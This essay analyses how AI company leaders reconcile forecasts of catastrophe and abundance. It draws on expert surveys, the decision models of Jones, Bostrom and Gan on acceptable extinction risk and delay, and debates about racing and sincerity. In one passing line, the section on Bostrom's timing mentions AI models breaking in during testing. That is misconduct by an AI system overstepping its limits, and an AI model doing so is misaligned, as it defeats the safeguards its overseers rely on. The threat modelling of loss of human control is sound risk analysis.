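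The same is true of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output, which would be around $600 billion today, and Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei expects AI to create fortunes of several trillion dollars. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that ordinary people could lose their political influence once the economy no longer needs them. This could happen in a country that has already cured most diseases and is richer than any in history.

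Success in handling the other four risks could make indirect effects worse. Amodei introduces these effects by supposing that people have dealt with those risks and begun to enjoy the benefits of AI. In one of his examples, an AI watches a person's every move and dictates what they do and say, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride.

Reducing one risk can also worsen another. Amodei notes that developers need time to make AI safe, but democracies that take too long could fall behind autocracies. He fears that overreacting to bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

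These details change the story's forecast. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself during the passage, and 30% of the futures in which it survives end in lasting repression or extreme inequality. The chance of shared plenty is then 56%, and there is a 24% chance that humanity survives but never reaches it.

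## What expert surveys show about the shape of expectations

Most AI researchers don't seem to expect a future that is either wonderful or terrible. In the largest survey to ask about the whole range of outcomes, respondents on average gave about a third of the probability to the two extremes and two thirds to the outcomes in between. But this average covers thousands of people, some of whom may expect one extreme or the other, and the answers are now three years old.

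### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. It offered them $50 each, and 15% of those it reached replied. The results, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, did not appear in a journal until October 2025, so the forecasts are two years older than the journal article. For example, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, which coding agents can already do.

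For one question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 respondents were asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" | 23% | 10% |
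| "On balance good" | 29% | 25% |
| "More or less neutral" | 21% | 20% |
| "On balance bad" | 18% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 9% | 5% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for its own category. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median, so a minority of respondents must have given it far more than 10%.

On average, respondents gave the two extreme categories a combined probability of 32% and the three middle categories 68%. A bar chart of the means has a single peak, at "on balance good". The categories have no stated widths, so a density curve could still have two peaks if each extreme covered only a tenth of the scale of value. But premise 3 is about the total probability of the middle, which is 68% whatever the widths.

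Other surveys found a similar pattern. In 2019, 524 researchers answered the same question, and their median estimates for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. In AI Impacts' own series, the median for "extremely good" halved from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years.

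Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out, respondents' average forecast shifted slightly away from both extremes. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from those two had much the same opinions in 2023 as everyone else, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

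Many researchers could still sincerely both warn of disaster and promise abundance. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%. But someone who gives each extreme 5% leaves 90% for the middle, so these figures show how common mixed hopes and fears are, but very little about how many people have a forecast with two peaks.

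### From averages to individual answers

Very different groups of people could produce the same averages. Every researcher might give exactly the mean answer, or 32% might be pure two-outcome forecasters, who divide all their probability between the two extremes, while the other 68% give the extremes none.

The other published figures rule out that second group, because its median for "extremely good" would be zero. At most about 40% of respondents could have held a two-outcome view, giving the extremes together 80% or more, because a larger group would by itself have pushed the average for the extremes above 32%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the same article that one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 25%. No more than about a tenth could therefore have had a forecast like the one Amodei gave in 2025, with 25% on the bad extreme and 75% on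 the good one. The true shares could be much lower than these limits.

Respondents to this survey did split into two camps on another question, when machines will be able to do every human job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at individual forecasts and found that for 2080 and 2100, a large cluster of respondents gave a probability near zero and another gave one near 100%, so the average represented neither. This split was between people and concerned timing, so it doesn't show that any one person expects two clusters of outcomes.

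To find individual two-outcome forecasts, someone would have to examine the answers one by one. Let p₁ be the probability that a respondent gives to "extremely bad", p₂ to "on balance bad", and so on up to p₅ for "extremely good". An answer is U-shaped if each end is higher than the category next to it:

p₁ > p₂ and p₅ > p₄

A U-shaped answer can still have a likely middle, so the analyst also needs the middle share,

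M = p₂ + p₃ + p₄

The table applies both measures to the survey's mean, Amodei's figures and two invented answers.

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | U-shaped? | Middle share, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey mean | 9% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 23% | No | 68% |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | Yes | 0% |
| Invented: shallow U | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 30% | Yes | 50% |
| Invented: optimist | 2% | 3% | 5% | 15% | 75% | No | 23% |

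Only Amodei's answer fits the two-outcome defence. The shallow U has two peaks but puts half of the probability in the middle. The optimist puts fairly little probability in the middle but hardly any on catastrophe, and so has little to warn about.

The analyst would have to choose cut-offs, such as an M of at most 20% and a p₁ of at least 10%, and check whether slightly different cut-offs change the result. People often give round numbers, so many answers will have ties between neighbouring categories or sit exactly on a cut-off. It would also be worth comparing respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI with those who haven't, since the first group may have absorbed the two-outcome picture from the literature on AI risk.

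Nobody appears to have published a count of U-shaped answers about outcomes, but anyone could make one, because AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also links to Adamczewski's open-source code, which Adamczewski used only to study timing. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote its *FAQ* about the survey's methods in late 2025.

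### Newer evidence from 2026

The LEAP expert panel has more recent forecasts, though on a different question. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

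On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, leaving 30% for all the lower levels together. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave almost the same answers. Individual answers were also concentrated at level 8. Among experts who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so they now expect AI to matter more.

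The scale measures how much AI changes society, not whether the change is good. Extinction and near-utopia would presumably both be at or near the top. A forecast that peaked at both outcomes would therefore have a single peak on this scale, at level 9 or 10. The experts' forecast peaks lower, and they gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of only 35%. This is evidence that most experts don't expect an extreme result by 2040, but they could still expect one later.

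Many of the panel's experts expect AI to have mixed effects. About 73% thought it would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, while 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% expected both. Overall, 57.5% predicted a positive effect on the United States.

The panel's next two surveys also suggest that experts take moderate outcomes seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity far less likely. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by 10% or more in 2050 if progress is rapid. Growth of 10% is only the bottom of the 10–20%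 range that Amodei has suggested AI could make possible.

None of these questions asked experts to spread their probability from extinction to utopia, so they can't replace the 2023 survey.

People who work on AI safety are much more worried. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked participants for the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a smaller group gave 50% or more, including nine who gave at least 70%.

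This second cluster shows disagreement between people, and with so few answers it may partly reflect chance and the appeal of 50% as a round number. Participants gave only the probability of the bad outcome, so their answers don't show how they would divide the remaining probability. Someone who answered 25% might expect near-utopia in every other case, as Amodei's figures imply, or something much like the present.

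In the same survey, about 73% of participants wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Some would count such a state as doom and others as a middle outcome, but people would survive under it, unlike in an extinction caused by a failure of alignment.

### Who answered

Estimates of extreme risk depend heavily on who gives them. Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The table shows the tournament's results beside the safety leaders' answers.

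| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

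Part of the gap exists because disempowerment is broader than extinction and the safety leaders also had to consider other causes, such as nuclear war. But few people make a career in AI safety unless they already think the danger is large. A commenter on the published results also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas and, before the survey, had promoted essays arguing for some of those ideas. The organisers doubted that the essays had much influence.

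The 2023 survey has less of this problem. AI Impacts described its topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients wouldn't have known that it included questions about extinction. In the FAQ, Grace reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample. So that median can't be due to worried researchers being especially keen to take part.

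The true average for the two extremes may be a little below 32% because of a known response bias. Women were only about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The effect must be small, because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. Other biases could be larger, since 85% of those researchers didn't reply, but AI Impacts looked for them and found none that would change the results much.

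### How the wording affects the shape

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Besides the question with five categories, each respondent answered one of three direct questions about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answers were 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%, well above the 9% for "extremely bad". Yet that category gives extinction as its example, and anyone who considers disempowerment extremely bad should assign the category at least as high a probability as they give in the direct question.

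Some respondents may think, as Musk does, that people could lose control to AI and still live well. Several safety leaders made a similar point about their own answers. Another possible reason is that people who divide 100% among a list of categories tend to put something in each. Someone with no opinion might give all five categories 20%, which would put 60% in the middle three. The survey figure of 68% isn't much higher, so the list itself may explain part of it.

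If the 9% for "extremely bad" is replaced with 19.4%, the highest of the direct answers, and the three middle categories shrink in proportion, the average forecast becomes 23%, 25%, 18%, 15% and 19%, from extremely good to extremely bad. The three middle categories still total about 58%, so a middle outcome remains likely, but the forecast now has a second peak at "extremely bad". The number of peaks therefore depends on small changes in the wording of the question.

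The phrase "on balance good" is also vague. A world with cures for most diseases and mass unemployment might be "extremely good" to one respondent and "on balance good" to another. Some of the probability assigned to "on balance good" could therefore belong to what company leaders call abundance. But even if all of it did, "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" would still account for 39% of the probability, far more than the two-outcome view allows.

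Respondents' other answers give more reason for caution. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every human task by 2047, but every human job only by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, but regards the survey's numbers as rough estimates. The LEAP panel's scenarios may also have influenced experts' answers. A commenter on titotal's post complained that even the "slow progress" scenario assumed very rapid advances.

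### How typical the company leaders are

Like the leaders, researchers commonly take both extremes seriously, but their average forecast gives more than a little probability to outcomes in between. Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" matches the safety leaders' median, and about nine in ten AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or lower. His 75% for things going "really, really well" is more than three times the researchers' average for "extremely good".

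Yet Amodei's odds between the two extremes, 75% good and 25% bad, are very close to the researchers' average. Leaving out the three middle categories of that average and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 72% for "extremely good" and 28% for "extremely bad". He may have agreed with the average researcher if he meant only to compare the two extremes when he answered on stage, but few researchers could have shared his view if he meant that nothing else was likely.

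Musk is also much more hopeful than the researchers. He put the favourable scenario at about 90% and the negative one at about 10%, while the researchers gave good outcomes of any size 52% on average and bad ones 27%. Even if his favourable scenario includes neutral outcomes, the comparable figure for the researchers is only 73%.

Researchers' views may have moved closer to the leaders' since 2023. LEAP's experts raised their estimates of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026, and larger effects make more extreme outcomes possible. But the same panel forecast that life satisfaction would be almost unchanged in 2040 even with rapid progress, which is far from near-utopia.

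## Whether the reconciliation justifies building advanced AI

Even if a leader's forecast is consistent, sincere and correct, building advanced AI might still be wrong. The forecast gives the probability of each outcome, but the decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and on what would happen if the leader did something else. Premise 6, that careful developers have reason enough to build despite the remaining risk, implies a judgment about both.

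### A gamble against never building

Suppose that a catastrophe is worth 0, a future like today's without advanced AI is worth 1, and the good outcome is worth G. If p is the probability of catastrophe and every other outcome is good, building has an expected value of (1 − p)G. It beats never building when

p < 1 − 1/G

If G is 100, building is better at any risk below 99%. If G is 1.5, building is better only at risks below 33%. Two people could share Amodei's 25% risk estimate and still disagree about building, because one thinks a world of cured diseases and plenty would be 100 times as good as ours and the other thinks it would be 1.2 times as good.

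The gamble doesn't require an empty middle. Let g be the probability of the good outcome, and suppose that every middle outcome is exactly as good as today. Building is then worth gG + (1 − p − g), which is more than 1 when

g(G − 1) > p

The probability of a middle outcome cancels out, so only the two extremes matter. With Amodei's 2025 figures, building is justified if G is above 1.33. With the average answers of AI researchers in 2023, the threshold is similar, at 1.39, even though they put 68% on middle outcomes, 9% on the bad extreme and 23% on the good one. But if those middle outcomes were a fifth worse than today, perhaps because many were dictatorships, the threshold with the researchers' answers would rise to nearly 2.

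The answer therefore depends on how people measure value. If value is proportional to income, a hundredfold rise in income gives a G of 100, but if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, G could stay close to 1 however rich people become.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked through this problem after watching AI developers both cheer and warn. His rough calculations surprised him, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In the resulting paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, he first imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, but each year brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. The society should keep going as long as

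δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is now the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year and the right side is the gain. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists value a year of life at around $250,000, so v(c) is now about 6. With these rates, the society should stop when it reaches 10.

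How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the society should run the AI for 40 years. People would then consume 55 times as much, with a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never switch the AI on in either case. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, so the useful result is how much the answer changes between them.

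In his second model, all the danger comes at the moment of adoption, and he calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction is worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the yearly death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1.01, utility is almost logarithmic, and when γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the last.

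| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The gamble above explains why the limit is only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, life today scores 6 and life with unlimited goods scores 7, so G is 7/6 and the limit is about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the same gain without AI, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

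Longer lives matter far more than greater wealth because this ceiling doesn't limit their value. A person who risks death to live longer is risking years of life to gain more of them. For γ of 2 or 3, doubling everyone's lifespan raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter.

At these values of γ in Jones's model, Amodei's 25% risk, if it means extinction, is therefore acceptable only if AI also makes people live much longer. The 10–20% growth Amodei also describes couldn't justify that risk, so the cures for disease would have to. A leader who promised only goods and income could not justify even a 10% risk, no matter how much they promised.

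Jones's limits may be too high, because he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents everything that later generations would have done. When Jones lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the limit for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if they double. Part of that rise comes from faster population growth, because he assumes that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, and he adds up the wellbeing of everyone in the larger population. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has less reason to accept such a gamble.

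### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In earlier work, Bostrom argued for putting the avoidance of existential catastrophe first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines the question from the viewpoint of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without an operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe, whereas everyone alive now will die without some medical breakthrough.

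Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. An aligned superintelligence might cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. The ratio of the two, G, is then 35, and launching the superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, G would be 1.5 and the risk would have to be below 33%.

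The 97% is a fact about averages in a simple model. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. A mild preference for the present also changes the result dramatically. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the limit is

1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 0.44

or 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who can't benefit from a longer life if they are never born.

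### Building later and more safely

The comparison so far has been between building advanced AI and never building it. Few of the leaders' critics need to rely on that comparison, because a company could also build advanced AI later, when it is less dangerous.

Let q be the risk of catastrophe after a delay, and let L be the share of the good outcome's value that people lose by waiting. If the good outcome is so much better than today that the waiting period itself hardly counts, the delay is better when

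(1 − q)(1 − L) > 1 − p

The value of the good outcome, G, cancels out of the comparison between a 25% risk now and a 15% risk in five years. However large G is, building now is better only if waiting loses more than about 12% of it. The promise of abundance can therefore justify building advanced AI rather than never building it, without justifying building it quickly.

For people alive today, the main drawback of waiting is that some will die first. Bostrom's 40-year average implies that 2.5% of people die each year, so about 12% would die during a five-year delay and lose their chance at a longer life. The delay's benefits and harms in the example would then be roughly equal. But his assumption of a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He also notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of humanity.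 At that rate, under 4% would die during the five-year delay, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 25% to just 22%. For someone who also cares about the many generations that might follow, a five-year delay matters very little, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake.

How long to wait depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

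p = (m₀ − m₁)/(λ + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and λ is the rate at which the risk falls. Until then, a further year of safety research saves more expected years of life than the deaths during that year cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
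|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. With a starting risk of 25%, the formula gives almost the same wait whether the risk falls by 10% each year (2.8 years) or by half each year (2.9 years), but the risk at launch is 19% in the first case and 3% in the second. If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting only means that more people die before the launch, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately at a 25% risk.

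Bostrom also considers a more realistic pattern, in which safety research speeds up once people have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause after the system is finished is between zero and 16 months. His policy is to reach the capability quickly and then wait before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This works only if a company can safely keep such a system in the laboratory, and recent break-ins by AI models during testing make that doubtful.

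Jones left delay out of his paper, though he accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden's extension of the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes the option to pause. According to a note from August 2025, the code for the pause results contained an error, and with corrected code some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

### The limit set by rivals

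If a company waits too long, someone less careful may build the system first. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to finish development before a rival catches up. His scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to dominating the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of permanent loss of human control. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months.

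Without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing the danger down to the ceiling would mean halving it almost six times, which Gan estimates would take a little over 17 months if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety.

Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then catch up. If a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, work that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth a year later. A laboratory that starts a year late can therefore repeat the original schedule and use much of the remaining computing power for safety. In the least favourable case where Gan can guarantee both promises this way, the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

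These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises. In his model, slowing down is also not enough by itself, because a slower schedule adds months in which a dangerous system is in use. The extra time helps only if people use it to make the systems safer.

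Pauses can also backfire, and Bostrom lists over a dozen ways. For example, a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push research to less scrupulous countries, or create a police apparatus that outlives its purpose. If hardware keeps improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate systems.

### Whether stopping is untenable

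In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company refuses to build powerful AI, he argued, others will build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he thought authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable and no agreement to stop could be enforced. He saw room for only a slight slowdown, in which democracies deny their rivals advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

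If he is right that others would build advanced AI anyway, the comparison between building it and never building it doesn't apply to a single company. But the benefits would also arrive without that company, so Anthropic can't justify its work by pointing to cured diseases if another laboratory would soon have cured them. It has to justify the work by making the outcome safer, and perhaps freer, than it would otherwise be.

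Amodei makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts the best researchers, which pushes competitors to copy it. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also "accelerates the field".

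Either effect could be larger. Suppose a careful company's example lowers the risk of catastrophe from 27% to 25%, but its success makes advanced AI arrive a year sooner. If another year of safety research would have cut the 27% risk by a tenth, the risk without the company would have been 24.3%, so its participation made things slightly worse. If its example had lowered the risk to 22%, its participation would have helped. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the people best placed to judge have a financial interest in the answer. Joining the race is therefore poor evidence that a company is either careful or reckless.

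The argument about rivals is also weaker as a justification for the industry than for any single company. Suppose the risk is 25% if two companies race, 24% if one slows down and 15% if both do. Each chief executive can truthfully say that slowing down alone would achieve little, but slowing down together would cut the risk by two fifths. They should therefore seek an agreement or ask governments to impose one.

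Karpf objects to leaving that job to Amodei. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about. A company in the lead affects how fast its rivals feel they must go, so its chief executive can't treat the speed of the race as entirely outside his control.

Amodei has partly changed his mind. Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. He explained that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By November he was proposing legal speed limits, though he still considered a full stop "infeasible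 and undesirable". He also applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline is far from a treaty, but it weakens the claim that rivals cannot cooperate at all.

### The people who bear the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises a problem of consent for the companies. A surgeon who is sure an operation would benefit a patient still needs the patient's consent. A few developers building advanced AI would affect everyone, so by the same standard they would need everyone's consent.

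People's interests also differ. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. Someone with five years left would gain on average from launching it at any risk below 80%, while a child with 75 years left would gain only if the risk were below 21%. At Amodei's 25%, the launch would be worth the risk for the first person but not for the child. Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also have more to gain and less to lose, which he considers a reason to move faster if society gives priority to the worst off. Developers have a further incentive, since a successful launch could bring them exceptional profit and glory.

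Nobody could obtain the agreement of eight billion people, and a ban on advanced AI would also impose a risk on patients who might otherwise have lived to see a cure. These are good reasons not to require unanimous consent, but they don't show that a company should decide instead, because governments routinely make choices that benefit some citizens and endanger others, and voters can remove them. Amodei agrees that society "must have a say", and one of his reasons for slowing down is to allow more time for public debate.

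The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei. He regards them as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits only some of Bostrom's results, since Bostrom recommends waiting several years when the risk is high and safety research is working. Bostrom also writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy by itself. Häggström's stronger objection is that his own life is among those Bostrom's averages include, and he doesn't want to take the risk of building advanced AI. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

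### Whether the warnings are also advertising

Someone can state a consistent forecast without believing it. Many critics suspect that AI leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful.

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, gives a careful version of this objection in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that investors who pay enormous sums for AI companies want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it can surely handle some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public at the time, and Anthropic did so the next month. Quartz had similarly said in January that *The Adolescence of Technology* read partly as "a positioning statement".

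Serazio thinks a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it can help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. He does not conclude that the danger is invented. If he is right, the commercial benefit of a warning reveals little about whether the speaker believes it, but it does make the warning weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose that a sincere leader is 90% likely to warn the public and an insincere one 60%, because warnings also sell. An observer who starts with even odds should become only 60% confident of sincerity after hearing a warning. Starting from the same even odds, the observer should become 83% confident after seeing an action that requires a sacrifice, if 50% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would take it.

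The timing of the warnings is also evidence against a purely commercial motive. Musk was giving them in 2014, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. But people who come to profit from a belief they formed sincerely have less reason to question it.

### What a sincere believer would do

A leader who really saw a 25% chance of disaster and a 75% chance of a wonderful future might keep building, and might even race if he thought his rivals were more dangerous. But he would value small reductions in risk very highly. If the disaster is extinction, lowering its probability from 25% to 24% saves about 80 million lives on average. To reduce the risk, he should be willing to give up a good deal of revenue and secrecy, accept outside inspection, and support rules that bind his own company as well as its rivals. He should also say what evidence would make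 him stop.

| Expected conduct | What the companies did in 2026 | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice revenue or secrecy | OpenAI and Anthropic published data on their models' progress | Anthropic's claim that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead is its own |
| Accept inspection | Anthropic began working with embedded outside evaluators | It withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative about its speed |
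| Support rules that bind everyone | Amodei proposed legislation, and OpenAI proposed shared limits | The companies have not agreed on any limit |
| Say when to stop | Amodei would stop if he came to think safe AI impossible | He has not said what level of risk would be too high |

Anthropic said it withheld that evidence because it might help other developers go faster, a reason that both a sincere believer and a company protecting trade secrets would give.

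### Limits, replies and resignations

*People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's November proposal to limit superintelligence, argues for both building AI and restricting it on the grounds that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. According to Faisal, they want every leading laboratory to share their commitment never to build superintelligence if doing so means giving up human control. That commitment implies that they prefer a world without superintelligence to one in which people have certainly lost control. But it sets no limit on the risk of losing control, so a person could sincerely make it while taking a 20% risk.

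OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself". Publishing the figures is better evidence of sincerity than any warning, although it is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

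Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but saw drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more capable, and the limit would push companies to rely more on that stage.

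Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Even so, if advanced AI were two years away, halving the speed would give safety researchers the two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

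Some people who share the leaders' fears have drawn the opposite conclusion about what to do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he insisted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His testimony supports the leaders' sincerity but makes their conduct harder to excuse, since he was accusing them of knowingly gambling with lives. However, he could speak from experience only about colleagues he knew, and his resignation is stronger evidence of his convictions than of theirs.

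In October, Yoshua Bengio went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One objection is that the companies would then employ fewer people who worry about safety. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top suggests an answer, though he doesn't draw it himself. If talented people can change how the whole industry behaves by choosing the most responsible employer, they might also change it by refusing to work for any of them. That might slow the companies down, or it might merely leave less cautious people in charge. The outcome depends on how easily the companies could replace those who refuse, and AI already does a growing share of the research.
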